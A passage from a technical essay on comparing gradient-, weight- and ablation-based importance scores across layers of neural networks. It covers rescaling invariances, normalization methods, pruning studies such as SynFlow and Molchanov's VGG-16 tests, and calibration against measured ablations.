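Kim chose the factors as a stress test, and people don't normally multiply one head's query weights by ten after training. Kim also measured how much scales differ in ordinary models. In eight public text and image classifiers, giving the two matrices in each pair equal norms required factors between 0.837 and 1.077. The norms of value and output matrices differed more than those of query and key matrices, but the largest ratio was only 1.43.

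There is a reason for this near-balance. Since the loss doesn't depend on $c$, its derivative with respect to $c$ must be zero. At $c=1$ this gives

$$\langle W_Q,\nabla_{W_Q}L\rangle=\langle W_K,\nabla_{W_K}L\rangle ,$$

where $\langle W,\nabla_W L\rangle$ stands for the sum, over all weights in a matrix, of weight times gradient. Gradient descent with very small steps changes $\lVert W\rVert^2$ at the rate $-2\langle W,\nabla_W L\rangle$. The squared norms of the two matrices therefore rise or fall by the same amount, and a pair that starts out balanced stays close to it. Real training uses larger steps and other optimizers, so the balance is only approximate. In practice it seems to hold up well. When Kim fine-tuned DistilBERT for three passes through its training data, the summary measures of imbalance did not change to three decimal places.

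Kim also tried milder factors, between 0.5 and 2, which still changed the selected heads. The mean overlap of the top three heads was 0.79 in DistilBERT and between 0.56 and 0.74 in six other combinations of model and task. For RoBERTa on a paraphrase task, pruning by the two rankings gave accuracies 18 percentage points apart. On a sentiment task, the gap was under one point.

These results show that raw gradient rankings are fragile, but a factor of 2 is well outside the natural range. One of Kim's experiments suggests that the natural imbalance does little harm in small classifiers straight out of training. When Kim removed 28 low-ranked heads from RoBERTa in four rounds, accuracy ended at 89.2% for the untouched model and 88.2% for a copy with balanced matrices. When Kim removed the highest-ranked heads instead, both ended at 68.6%. These measurements don't cover the natural imbalance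 of large chat models.

Models are often modified after training, though. Kim points out that some methods of quantization, which stores weights with fewer bits, first shift scale from one matrix to another. Interpretability software can make similar changes. TransformerLens, a library for studying language models, rewrites weights in several ways by default, according to the documentation of its *transformer_lens.weight_processing module*. One way is to fold the learned gains of each normalization step into the matrices that read its output, which multiplies each affected weight by a gain and divides its gradient by the same gain. If an early layer has gains of 0.5, a late one has gains of 2, and an affected matrix in each has a gradient of norm 1, the norms after folding are 2 and 0.5. Srivastava and Kanan found that gains tend to rise with depth, so folding can alter the trend across layers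 as well as single values. Two people who study the same model with different software could easily disagree about which layer has the largest gradients.

### Which scores pass

Multiplying a head's value matrix by 4 and dividing its output matrix by 4 changes some scores and not others:

| Score | Effect of the rescaling |
|---|---|
| Norm of the value matrix | × 4 |
| Norm of the value vectors | × 4 |
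| Gradient norm of the value matrix | ÷ 4 |
| Gradient norm of the output matrix | × 4 |
| Effect of adding a small vector of fixed length to the values | ÷ 4 |
| Weight times gradient, for each weight | none |
| Value vector times its gradient | none |
| Mahalanobis distance of the value vector | none |
| Effect of removing the head | none |

Raw norms of weights, activations or gradients don't give a meaningful ranking across layers, because they can change when layers are rescaled in ways that leave the network's output the same. The product of a quantity and its own gradient is unaffected because the two scale factors cancel. Gradients with respect to the model's input are also unaffected, since the input isn't rescaled. Ablation scores are unaffected because they measure a change in the output.

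Kim tested three remedies that follow from this. The most direct is to remove each head and measure the root-mean-square change in the model's output scores, which takes a separate run for every head. A cheaper score multiplies the norm of each matrix by the norm of its gradient and combines the results:

$$I_h=\Big(\sum_p \lVert W_p\rVert^2\,\lVert\nabla_{W_p}L\rVert^2\Big)^{1/2},$$

where $p$ runs over the matrices of head $h$. The third remedy keeps the raw gradient but first rescales each pair so that both matrices have the same norm. Every rescaled copy of a model then becomes the same balanced model, and any score computed from it will agree. With each remedy, the top three heads were identical before and after rescaling in all 66 tests.

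These remedies guarantee only agreement. In the ELECTRA case, balancing makes the two selections identical, but Kim warns that the shared selection can still be bad.

Some rewritings go beyond rescaling. *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) notes that any invertible matrix $R$ can mix the entries of the value vectors, provided the output matrix undoes it:

$$W_V\to RW_V,\qquad W_O\to W_OR^{-1}.$$

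Only the product $W_OW_V$ affects the output. Under this larger family, a single weight's score can change even if the score is a product of weight and gradient. For example, suppose two value weights read the same input coordinate and both equal 1, with gradients 1 and −1. SNIP, the absolute value of weight times gradient, gives each a score of 1. Rotating the value vectors by 45 degrees changes the weights to $(\sqrt2,0)$ and the gradients to $(0,-\sqrt2)$. Both scores are now 0, although the model computes the same function. The signed sum of weight times gradient is 0 in both versions. In general, the dot product of a whole value vector with its gradient doesn't depend on $R$. The Mahalanobis distance of a value vector doesn't either, because the covariance matrix changes along with the vectors.

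For a gradient score that survives any such mixing, Kim works with the product itself. Let $Z$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to $M=W_OW_V$. The score is

$$\lVert \Pi_O Z+Z\,\Pi_V-\Pi_O Z\,\Pi_V\rVert_F ,$$

where $\Pi_O$ projects onto the directions that the head can write to and $\Pi_V$ onto the directions that it can read. This keeps the part of $Z$ that small changes to the two matrices can act on. It gives one number for a whole head and can't rank the individual dimensions inside it, which makes sense, since $R$ can mix those dimensions freely.

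Even ablation scores can depend on where a model stores its constants. Many models add a bias to the value vectors. Because a head's attention weights sum to one, this bias adds the same constant to the head's output for every input, and TransformerLens by default moves that constant into a bias for the whole layer. Suppose a head writes 5 from its bias and between −1 and 1 from the tokens it reads. Setting the head's output to zero removes about 5 before the move but at most 1 after it. Replacing the output with its average removes only the varying part in both cases. Average ablation therefore passes the test under this rewriting, but zero ablation fails it. Multiplying the gradient by the difference between two activations also passes, but multiplying it by the activation itself can give a different score when a constant moves.

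Whether a ranking of layers by residual stream norm passes the test depends on the model's normalization. LayerNorm subtracts the mean, so one can add the same number to every entry of the stream at any layer without affecting the output. For example, LayerNorm treats the vectors (3, 5) and (−1, 1) identically, although their norms are 5.83 and 1.41. The ranking therefore fails the test in a LayerNorm model such as GPT-2. RMSNorm doesn't subtract the mean, so it allows no such shift. One can still rescale everything that writes to the stream, but the skip connection has no weights to adjust, so the factor has to be the same at every layer and the ranking doesn't change. The ranking therefore passes the test, even in a model like Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where the norm hardly differs between harmful and harmless prompts. The stream's growth with depth is a real property of the computation, but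 a score that reflects it need not have anything to do with safety.

### Equal totals in every layer

Weight times gradient passes the rescaling test, but layer size can still determine its average. For example, the identity for queries and keys means that weight times gradient has the same total over the query matrix as over the key matrix. MiMo-7B's query matrix has four times as many weights as its key matrix, so, leaving biases aside, its average per weight has to be a quarter as large. This ratio is the same whatever the loss measures, including refusal.

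Tanaka, Yamins and colleagues (2020), in *Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow*, prove a law of this kind for whole networks. Take one hidden neuron with input $z$ and output $\phi(z)$, and let $R$ be any number computed from the network's output. For a nonlinearity such as ReLU, $\phi(z)=\phi'(z)\,z$, and therefore

$$\sum_{\text{in}}\theta\,\frac{\partial R}{\partial\theta}
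= z\,\frac{\partial R}{\partial z}
=\phi(z)\,\frac{\partial R}{\partial\phi(z)}
=\sum_{\text{out}}\theta\,\frac{\partial R}{\partial\theta}.$$

The weights $\theta$ leading into a hidden neuron have the same total score as the weights leading out of it. Summing these scores over each layer's neurons, one layer after another, shows that every layer of a simple network without biases has the same total score, $\sum_c y_c\,\partial R/\partial y_c$, where the $y_c$ are the network's outputs.

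When layers have the same total score, the average score per weight is inversely proportional to the layer's size. If the total is 100, a layer of 1,000 weights averages 0.1 and a layer of 100,000 weights averages 0.001. A global ranking will put most of the small layer's weights above most of the large layer's, unless the scores within each layer vary a great deal. The small layer's weights may well matter more individually, since fewer of them carry the same signal. But if the top 1% of weights are concentrated in the small layer, that mostly reflects the layer's size.

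Pruning shows how ranking weights across layers can go wrong. When Tanaka and colleagues scored the untrained weights of an image classifier by SNIP and removed the lowest-ranked ones, the largest layer lost its weights fastest. At high enough compression, it lost all of them while other layers still had some. This failure, which they call layer collapse, disconnects the network's input from its output, so no later training can make it work. Removing weights at random emptied the layer with the fewest weights first. Ranking by absolute value emptied the widest layers first, because standard initialization gives wide layers smaller weights.

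Their remedy, SynFlow, removes the weights in 100 small steps and recomputes the scores after each one. As a layer shrinks, fewer weights share its fixed total, so their average score rises and they become less likely to be removed. SynFlow computes the scores from the absolute value of every weight, so all the scores are positive. Tanaka and colleagues prove that a method with positive scores, equal layer totals and small enough steps never empties a layer unless it has to.

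SynFlow is competitive with SNIP even though it uses no data. Tanaka and colleagues discuss a follow-up study that randomly shuffled the surviving weights within each layer. The shuffling made little difference to the trained network's accuracy at moderate compression. For pruning before training, most of the useful information in these rankings seems to have been how many weights each layer kept. That doesn't carry over directly to trained models, whose weights have taken on particular roles, but a ranking can still work well for compression and be a poor guide to what individual weights do.

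Transformers don't fully meet the law's conditions. The law applies to signed sums, while SNIP takes absolute values. A layer with scores 3 and −1 has the same signed total as one with scores 1 and 1, but its absolute total is twice as large. The law also requires nonlinearities with $\phi(z)=\phi'(z)\,z$, which excludes GELU. Whole layers have equal totals only if everything passes through each layer's weights, which a transformer's skip connections prevent. Normalization also changes the law. If a normalization step directly follows a set of weights, their scale has no effect, and their signed scores sum to zero.

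However, the pattern can hold even where the proof does not apply. In the image classifier, SNIP's average scores were still roughly inversely proportional to layer size, with or without normalization steps. Transformer layers usually have the same shape, so the risk is greater when comparing modules of different sizes, such as key matrices with query matrices or attention with MLPs. Finding out whether the inverse relation holds there requires measuring the average score per weight in each kind of module.

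Layer collapse is less of a threat to language models because, if pruning empties a whole block, the skip connection still carries the residual stream to the next one. According to *Understanding Performance Collapse in Layer-Pruned Large Language Models via Decision Representation Transitions* (2026), models such as Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-4B tolerate the removal of several entire layers but fail abruptly when the removals reach the early and middle layers.

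Cutting the same share of weights from every layer, one of several layer-wise adjustments used in pruning, can remove too many from a small layer. Biswas (2026), in *Input-Layer Starvation*, pruned a small network that sorts internet traffic into 34 types, 33 of them attacks. Removing 80% of the weights in every layer left the first layer with 38 of its 192 weights, and almost half of its 64 filters no longer received any input. The average per-class F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms, fell from 0.54 to 0.27. Leaving the first layer unpruned prevented the collapse, and so did ranking all the network's weights together by size and pruning to the same overall compression. Pruning every layer by the same share is a reasonable way to avoid comparing scores across layers, but it amounts to assuming that all layers can spare the same proportion of their weights.

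### Which intervention, of what size, in which output

A score is comparable across layers if it estimates the effect of the same intervention at each layer. SNIP estimates the effect of setting one weight to zero, and attribution patching estimates the effect of replacing an activation with its value from another prompt. A raw gradient norm also corresponds to an intervention, a small training step.

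That makes raw gradients a sensible choice for some questions. In *Same Function, Different Trajectory*, Kim rescaled the matrix pairs of a partly trained 124-million-parameter language model. Its validation loss barely changed at first, but after further training its perplexity was 3.8 points worse than the original's. Rebalancing the pairs during training brought it within 0.02 of the original's. Someone who wants to know which weights an attacker's fine-tuning would alter first therefore needs the gradients of the weights the attacker would train, at their existing scale. The answer also depends on the optimizer, because Adam, a common choice, largely cancels a constant factor in the gradients. Those gradients are also weak evidence about where refusal happens now.

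How the size of an intervention is chosen can reverse a ranking. Suppose the stream has norm 10 at layer A and norm 100 at layer B, and the gradient of some measure of refusal has norm 1 at A and 0.2 at B. Adding a vector of length 1 to the stream, in the most effective direction, changes the measure by 1 at A and 0.2 at B. If the vector's length is instead 1% of the stream's norm, the measure changes by 0.1 at A and 0.2 at B. Layer A is therefore more sensitive to a disturbance of fixed length, while layer B is more sensitive to one proportional to the stream's norm. A third option is to set the size at each layer from differences that occur naturally in the data, such as the change from a harmless prompt to a harmful one. Even a well-defined intervention can mislead when components are redundant, since removing one of two heads that do the same job may change nothing.

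The choice of output matters most when researchers average over prompts. Let $m$ be the log-odds of refusal, so that the probability of refusal is $p=1/(1+e^{-m})$. The gradient of $p$ equals the gradient of $m$ times $p(1-p)$. That factor is 0.25 for a prompt on which the model is undecided ($m=0$) and about 0.0009 for one it almost always refuses ($m=7$). On any single prompt, the factor is the same for all layers, so it doesn't affect their ranking. In an average over many prompts, a score based on $p$ gives the undecided prompt about 270 times the weight of the clear one. If different layers matter for borderline and blatant requests, scores based on $p$ and $m$ can therefore rank the layers differently.

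## Ways of putting layers on one scale

Researchers who don't trust raw scores across layers usually rescale the scores within each layer and then rank all the components together. One invented example illustrates all the methods. Layer A has four components that score 40, 30, 20 and 10, and layer B has four that score 4, 3, 0.2 and 0.1. A researcher who wants the four most important components would choose all four from layer A by raw score, but two from each layer after most normalizations.

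Nobody can tell from the eight numbers alone which answer is right. Earlier, the raw score was $s_{\ell,i}=c_\ell\,q_{\ell,i}$, with $q$ the quantity of interest and $c_\ell$ an unwanted factor that belongs to the layer. Dividing each score by its layer's total gives

$$\frac{s_{\ell,i}}{\sum_j s_{\ell,j}}=\frac{c_\ell\,q_{\ell,i}}{c_\ell\sum_j q_{\ell,j}}=\frac{q_{\ell,i}}{\sum_j q_{\ell,j}} .$$

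The division cancels the unwanted factor, but it also removes any real difference in total importance between the layers, even if refusal depends ten times as much on layer A as on layer B.

### Formulas and assumptions

Each normalization makes some property of the scores the same in every layer. The adjusted scores are comparable across layers only if that property of the true importances is also the same in every layer.

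| Method | Adjusted score | Made equal in every layer | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 norm | $s_i/\sqrt{\sum_j s_j^2}$ | sum of squares | 0.73, 0.55, 0.37, 0.18 | 0.80, 0.60, 0.04, 0.02 |
| Sum | $s_i/\sum_j s_j$ | total | 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.55, 0.41, 0.03, 0.01 |
| Mean | $s_i/\bar s$ | average | 1.60, 1.20, 0.80, 0.40 | 2.19, 1.64, 0.11, 0.05 |
| Min-max | $(s_i-s_{\min})/(s_{\max}-s_{\min})$ | lowest and highest score | 1, 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 1, 0.74, 0.03, 0 |
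| z-score | $(s_i-\bar s)/\sigma$ | average and spread | 1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34 | 1.27, 0.69, −0.95, −1.01 |
| Rank | share of the layer scoring no higher | whole distribution | 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 | 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 |

All six methods rank the top two components of each layer in the top four, but their lower rankings differ. For example, A's 10 ranks sixth under the L2 norm, while B's 0.2 ranks sixth under min-max and z-scores.

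Dividing a layer's scores by their L2 norm, sum or mean gives different results when layers have different numbers of components. In a layer of $n$ equal scores, each adjusted score is $1/\sqrt n$ under the L2 norm, $1/n$ under the sum and 1 under the mean. A typical score is therefore lower in a layer of 512 components than in one of 64, by a factor of 2.8 with the L2 norm and 8 with the sum. Someone who divides by the sum assumes that a wide layer matters as much as a narrow one in total, so that each of its components matters less, while someone using the mean assumes that the average component matters equally in every layer.

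Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Thinner Convolutional Neural Networks Through Gradually Global Pruning*, divided scores by each layer's mean because raw scores based on activations ranked the first layer's filters lowest in their image classifier. A global ranking would have removed those filters first, and the network can't recognize anything without them. With the scores rescaled, they removed 5% of all neurons in each of seven rounds, retraining briefly after each round. Using a score based on weight size, accuracy fell from 87.32% to 86.76%. Removing an equal proportion from every layer, with the same score, gave 86.54%.

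That is a small gain, and dividing by the mean didn't prevent lopsided selections. The ranking by weight size left 6 of 512 neurons in one layer. A ranking by how much each neuron's response varies between images left 3 of 64 filters in the first layer, and accuracy fell to 81.88%. Layers with equal average scores can still have very different distributions. If a few components score far above the rest, they raise the layer's mean, and dividing by it makes most of the layer look unimportant.

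Min-max normalization is even more sensitive to extreme scores, because its scale depends on only two components. If A's highest score were 4,000 instead of 40, A's second component would fall from 0.67 to 0.005 and rank below B's third component, which has a raw score of 0.2. The L2 norm has the same problem in a layer this small, but it is much less sensitive in a large layer. For 512 scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, changing the highest to 10 increases the L2 norm by about a quarter and the min-max range tenfold.

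Min-max and z-scores have a separate problem because they subtract a value from every score. This moves the zero point, and for many scores zero means that a component has no effect. If a layer's four components score 103, 102, 101 and 100, they matter about equally, but min-max gives the last one 0, the same value it gives B's 0.1. Dividing by the L2 norm gives all four about 0.5, so they stay nearly equal.

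Ranking scores within each layer removes all information about their size, including the gaps between them. Taking the top half of all components by within-layer rank means taking the top half of every layer, so ranks and per-layer quotas are the same method for a single selection, though they differ when researchers add ranks to other scores. Both assume that every layer has the same share of important components. That assumption was badly wrong for the network for sorting internet traffic described earlier, whose small first layer failed when every layer lost 80% of its weights.

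Division by parameter count uses information from outside the scores:

$$\hat s_i=\frac{s_i}{P_i},$$

where $P_i$ is the number of weights in component $i$. If all eight components are the same size, this changes nothing and layer A keeps all four places. If each component has 2,000 weights in A and 100 in B, the scores per thousand weights are 20, 15, 10 and 5 in A and 40, 30, 2 and 1 in B, so each layer again gets two places. This is sensible for someone who wants to shrink a model, since it measures the damage per weight removed. It is less sensible for someone looking for the component that matters most for refusal, because a large component can have a large effect even if each of its weights contributes little. With weight times gradient, whose totals can be nearly equal across layers, it also favours small layers.

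Combining methods can make one of them redundant. Wang and colleagues' weight score is an average over a filter's weights, so it already divides by parameter count. If all filters in a layer are the same size, dividing by the layer's mean cancels that division.

### When normalization does harm

Suppose each of the eight scores is the measured increase in loss, in thousandths, from removing that component alone, and that the effects add up. Removing the four components with the lowest raw scores removes all of layer B and raises the loss by 7.3. Removing the four with the lowest normalized scores removes A's 20 and 10 and B's 0.2 and 0.1, which raises the loss by 30.3. The raw scores were already comparable across layers because they all measured the change in loss, and normalizing them made the damage about four times as large.

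If a flaw in the method instead made every score in layer B ten times too small, the true effects there would be 40, 30, 2 and 1. Removing layer B would then eliminate a total effect of 73, while removing the normalized choice would eliminate 33. Normalization would therefore be the better method, even though the eight scores are the same.

Normalization can also move noise up the ranking. If we add a layer C whose components have no effect, its scores of 0.02, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 are pure estimation error. Dividing by the layer's L2 norm turns the 0.02 into 0.76, which ranks it above A's 40, at 0.73. Its z-score of 1.73 is the highest of all twelve components. The problem grows with the size of the layer, because a z-score in a layer of $n$ components can't exceed $\sqrt{n-1}$, which is 1.73 for four components. Among 1,000 components with normally distributed noise, the highest z-score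 will usually be above 3. A global ranking by z-score would put several of these noise components ahead of everything in layers A and B.

Adding a constant $\varepsilon$ to the denominator limits the damage:

$$\hat s_{\ell,i}=\frac{s_{\ell,i}}{\sqrt{\sum_j s_{\ell,j}^2}+\varepsilon}.$$

With $\varepsilon=1$, the first component of layer C falls to 0.02, while the top two in A and B keep scores between about 0.5 and 0.72. But using the same $\varepsilon$ in every layer again relies on an assumption about scale, that the noise has a similar size in raw units everywhere. Repeating the measurement on other prompts is safer. If the order of the components in layer C changes at random each time, there is no reason to rank them.

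### The test on VGG-16

*Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference* (Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues, 2016) tested normalization against measured effects. The researchers used VGG-16, an image classifier whose 13 convolutional layers compute 4,224 feature maps (grids of activations, one per filter), and trained it further to recognize 200 species of birds. They then removed each feature map in turn and measured how much the loss changed. The absolute size of that change gave a true ranking, at least for removing one map at a time.

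The table shows how closely several scores that take less compute reproduced this ranking, measured by Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for the same order and about 0 for an unrelated one. The Taylor score multiplies activations by their gradients. Optimal Brain Damage, a method from 1990, multiplies the square of a weight by the second derivative of the loss.

| Score | Average within layers | All layers, raw | Divided by sum | Divided by L2 norm | Min-max |
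|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Optimal Brain Damage | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Spread of activations | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Average activation | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Size of weights | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.17 |

The Taylor score ranked maps well within each layer but poorly across the network. Dividing by the L2 norm raised its correlation across the network from 0.14 to 0.73. Optimal Brain Damage already had a correlation of 0.65 without normalization, and the same division lowered it to 0.60. Min-max normalization did worse than the L2 norm for all seven scores that Molchanov and colleagues tested, and worse than no normalization for four of them, including Optimal Brain Damage.

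Comparing the first two columns is a useful check for any score. If the correlation is high within layers but low across them, this suggests a scale problem, and normalization may well help. If the correlation across layers is at least as high as within them, the differences between layers probably carry real information, and normalization is likely to discard some of it.

The paper's other tests show the same pattern. L2 normalization improved the Taylor score and worsened the weight score in all five combinations of network and task. The weight score's correlation fell most, from 0.67 to 0.44, for AlexNet, an older image classifier, on its original task.

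Layer width may explain part of the L2 norm's success. VGG-16 has 64 maps in its first layer and 512 in each of its last six, so the L2 norm gives typical maps in the first layer higher scores than typical maps in the last. The measured effects also tended to fall with depth, so this trend in the scores happened to match them. Most transformers have the same number of heads in every layer, so the L2 norm would add no such trend to their head scores.

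Molchanov and colleagues also had a practical reason to normalize. They found that every layer of VGG-16 had some maps of high importance and some of low importance, and chose to spread the pruning over all layers. This is reasonable for compression, but a method that spreads the selection by design can't show whether refusal is concentrated in a few layers.

### An average where a sum belongs

It is odd that the Taylor score needed normalization at all. Activation times gradient has the units of the loss, so scores from different layers should already be comparable. The printed formula suggests a reason, though this is an inference and not something that Molchanov and colleagues propose. For a feature map with activations $h_1,\dots,h_M$ at its $M$ positions, they define

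$$\Theta=\left\lvert\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{\partial L}{\partial h_m}\,h_m\right\rvert .$$

The first-order estimate of the change in loss from setting the whole map to zero is

$$\Delta L\approx-\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{\partial L}{\partial h_m}\,h_m ,$$

which is a sum over positions and not an average. Dividing by $M$ wouldn't matter if all maps were the same size. But in VGG-16 the maps of the first layer have 224 × 224 positions and those of the last have 14 × 14, which is 256 times fewer. The average therefore understates the first layer's effects by a factor of 256 relative to the last layer's. Since $M$ is the same for every map in a layer, any division by a layer total, mean or norm corrects the error exactly.

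Molchanov and colleagues write that the raw Taylor score "ranks first layers higher", which seems to contradict this, because the averaging should push the first layers down. But they number ranks from 1 for the most important map to 4,224 for the least, so "higher" may mean a larger rank number, and therefore less important. That reading fits the data better. The measured effects were larger in early layers, so a raw score that was also higher there, and ranked maps well within each layer, is unlikely to have had a correlation of only 0.14.

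A later paper partly supports the explanation. Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues (2019), in *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning*, multiply each feature map by a "gate" $z$, a number fixed at 1, and use the gradient with respect to that gate:

$$\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial z}\right)^2=\left(\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{\partial L}{\partial h_m}\,h_m\right)^2 .$$

The new score is the full sum, not divided by $M$ or normalized by layer. On three image classifiers, its rank correlation with measured effects across all layers was between 0.93 and 0.999. On ResNet-101, a network with skip connections, the correlation was 0.965, compared with 0.287 for the 2016 score.

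The 2019 result also counts against a rival explanation, that the 2016 score was unreliable across layers because it measures variation between examples. In a trained network, the first-order change in loss averages to nearly zero over many examples, so a Taylor score measures how much that change varies from one example to the next. The 2019 score measures the same kind of variation and works well across layers without normalization.

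Still, the later paper doesn't test the division by $M$ on its own. It attributes the old method's failure to a normalization that assumed all layers were equally important, which doesn't hold in networks with skip connections. But it also changed where the score is read, which has a large effect. In ResNet-18, a smaller network, moving the gates in each block from after a batch normalization step to before it lowered the correlation across layers from 0.92 to 0.30. Batch normalization brings each feature map to a standard size over a batch of images. The likely reason for the drop is that this cancels any small change in a map's size, so the gradient at a gate placed before the step is close to zero even if removing the map would do serious damage. Dividing by a layer's norm can't correct this, because the gradient doesn't contain the missing information.

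Molchanov and colleagues warn that a summed score correlates poorly with true importance when the group of weights is too large, because positive and negative terms cancel. This could well be a problem for a whole MLP block.

A high correlation across layers can also be misleading. On VGG11, another network without skip connections, the 2016 score had a correlation of 0.97 over all layers but only 0.58 on average within a layer. It evidently captured the differences between layers but was mediocre at distinguishing filters within one. That may be good enough for a claim about which layers matter, but the correlation within the layer is the relevant one for a claim about a particular filter.

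### Choosing weights to protect in a language model

There is less evidence from language models. In *Parameter Importance is Not Static*, Lin, Xue and colleagues (2026) tried to stop a model from losing old skills while it learned new ones. They fine-tuned several open models on mathematics, code, logic and conversation in turn, freezing whichever 1% of weights had the highest scores at the time. Each weight's score was a running average of its squared gradient. They min-max normalized the scores within each layer before ranking all the weights together.

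On Llama 3 8B, they compared three ways of choosing the weights, using an average over all tasks on a scale from 0 to 10:

| Choice of weights | Average score |
|---|---|
| Global ranking of raw scores | 7.71 |
| Top 1% of every layer | 7.82 |
| Global ranking after min-max normalization | 7.98 |

The quota did better than raw scores, and normalization followed by a global ranking did better than both. Unlike a quota, min-max normalization lets one layer receive more protection than another if many of its weights score close to that layer's maximum.

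The gain from normalization seems real but modest, and its size is uncertain. In another table, Lin and colleagues report 7.83 for their method without normalization, which by its description should be the same variant that scored 7.71. The full method varied by only 0.03 between training runs, so chance probably doesn't explain the gap. If 7.83 is the right figure, raw scores did as well as the quota, and normalization added 0.15 instead of 0.27. That would match the other comparisons, in which normalization added 0.22 on Gemma 2 9B and, when the frozen weights stayed the same throughout training, 0.14 on Llama and 0.15 on Gemma.

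It is less clear why normalization helps. Lin and colleagues argue that raw scores concentrate protection in the layers with large gradients, and illustrate this with a bar chart of the layers. They label the chart a conceptual illustration, so it isn't a measurement of any model. And large gradients are no proof of bias. In their own derivation, if $H_{jj}$ is the second derivative of the old tasks' loss with respect to weight $j$, then moving that weight by $\delta$ raises the loss by about

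$$\tfrac12 H_{jj}\,\delta^2 ,$$

leaving aside interactions between weights, and the squared gradient serves as an estimate of $H_{jj}$. If training moves all weights by similar amounts, a layer with larger values really does need more protection, and the raw ranking should be the right one.

Two explanations are possible. The squared gradient may estimate sensitivity less accurately in some layers than in others, in which case normalization corrects an error. Or spreading the frozen weights over many layers may help for an unrelated reason, such as leaving every layer some room to learn. The final scores are consistent with both explanations. The same ranking can support the claim that a skill resides in certain layers only if the first explanation is true.

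### What ranks within layers can't settle

No layer-wide factor can change the order of components within a layer, so using only that order might avoid the problem. *FAIR-Pruner* (Lin, Hussien and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach and also proves that it has limits.

Their method uses two rankings in each layer. One orders components by how dispensable they look, for instance because they respond in the same way to every class of image. The other orders them by how much the loss would change without them. For each number $m$, let $R_\ell(m)$ be the $m$ most dispensable components in layer $\ell$ and $P_\ell(m)$ the $m$ most sensitive ones. The conflict between the two rankings is the share of components in both sets:

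$$\mathrm{ToD}_\ell(m)=\frac{\lvert R_\ell(m)\cap P_\ell(m)\rvert}{m}.$$

If one of the four most dispensable components is also among the four most sensitive, the conflict is 25%. The method removes as many components from each layer as it can without exceeding a conflict limit that is the same for all layers, so layers where the rankings conflict more lose fewer components.

The negative result is that, assuming the effects of removals add up, rankings within layers cannot determine which way of dividing a fixed number of removals between layers does more damage. For any two different divisions of the same total, some effect sizes consistent with every within-layer ranking make the first division more damaging, and others make it less damaging.

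In the invented example, removing the two lowest components from each layer loses a total score of 30.3, while removing all of layer B loses 7.3, so removing B is better. If B's scores are multiplied by 1,000, to 4,000, 3,000, 200 and 100, the order within each layer stays the same, but the losses become 330 and 7,300, so the first option is better. A rule that uses only the rankings within each layer makes the same choice in both cases, so it cannot be right in both. The same is true of any normalization that removes a layer's overall scale, such as L2 normalization or z-scoring, because multiplying B's scores by 1,000 doesn't change the normalized scores.

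Conflict between rankings can still be a good guide in practice. Lin, Hussien and colleagues used it to decide how many experts to remove from each layer of an Alibaba mixture-of-experts model with 1,440 experts. They then tested whether the model could tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The full model scored 57.7%. With half the experts removed, accuracy was 56.7% using their method and 51.9% when every layer lost the same number. With three quarters removed, the figures were 48.3% and 36.1%. Guessing on a yes-or-no question gives about 50%, so the lower figures probably include many answers that were neither yes nor no. The difference between the methods may therefore partly reflect whether the model can still answer in the required form. On a harder test of knowledge and reasoning, with half the experts removed, their method's gain over equal removal was under one percentage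 point.

Dividing removals well between layers can matter more than choosing the right components. In a VGG-16 network trained to sort small images into ten classes, the researchers used their method only to decide how much to remove from each layer, then picked the components at random. At 35% compression, accuracy was 77%. Random removal at the same rate in every layer gave 10.5%, about chance. Both selections were random within each layer, so the whole gap came from the division between layers, which a quota ignores.

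### Calibration against measured ablations

The information missing from the scores has to come from somewhere, and the most direct source is to remove some components and see what happens. For a small sample $T_\ell$ of components in each layer, measure the true effect $\Delta_{\ell,i}$ of removing each one, and fit one multiplier per layer by least squares:

$$k_\ell=\frac{\sum_{i\in T_\ell}\Delta_{\ell,i}\,s_{\ell,i}}{\sum_{i\in T_\ell}s_{\ell,i}^2},\qquad \hat s_{\ell,i}=k_\ell\,s_{\ell,i}.$$

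In the invented example, suppose removing A's second component, which scores 30, raises the loss by 0.30, so $k$ is 0.01 in layer A. If removing B's second component, which scores 3, raises the loss by 0.03, then $k$ is also 0.01 in layer B and the raw ranking stands. If removing it raises the loss by 0.30 instead, then $k$ is 0.1 in layer B, the calibrated scores there are 0.4, 0.3, 0.02 and 0.01, and each layer has two of the top four components. Two ablations are enough to tell these cases apart, which no normalization could do, provided the ablated components are typical of their layers.

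One ablation per layer is rarely enough in a real network, because the method assumes that scores are proportional to effects within each layer. In VGG-16, the Taylor score's correlation within layers ranged from 0.54 to 0.95, so the multiplier for some layers would depend heavily on which maps were sampled. Running 20 ablations in each of 13 layers would still take only 260 runs, compared with 4,224 for a complete ranking. The sample should include both low- and high-scoring components, because a multiplier can't correct a score that misses an important component altogether.

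Calibration makes a layer with no real effect easier to recognize. Layer C's scores are pure noise, so its measured effects would scatter around zero, and so would $k$. Calibration would leave the layer at the bottom of the ranking, whereas normalization had moved it to the top.

The measured effect should come from the intervention that the ranking is meant to predict. Lin, Xue and colleagues were concerned with gradual changes during training, so they checked their scores by adding small random changes to weights sampled from many layers and measuring the loss on an old task. The rank correlation was about 0.7 throughout training. This is decent support for the score, but one correlation for the whole sample can't show whether the remaining errors lie within layers or between them. Fitting a multiplier for each layer to the same measurements would show that, and could help decide between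 the two explanations for their gain from normalization.

Removing components one at a time also misses interactions. *FAIR-Pruner* includes a bound on the difference between the joint effect of removing a set $S$ and the sum of the separate effects:

$$\Big\lvert\Delta L(S)-\sum_{u\in S}\Delta L(\{u\})\Big\rvert\le\frac{\lambda}{2}\Big(\sum_{u\in S}b_u\Big)^2 .$$

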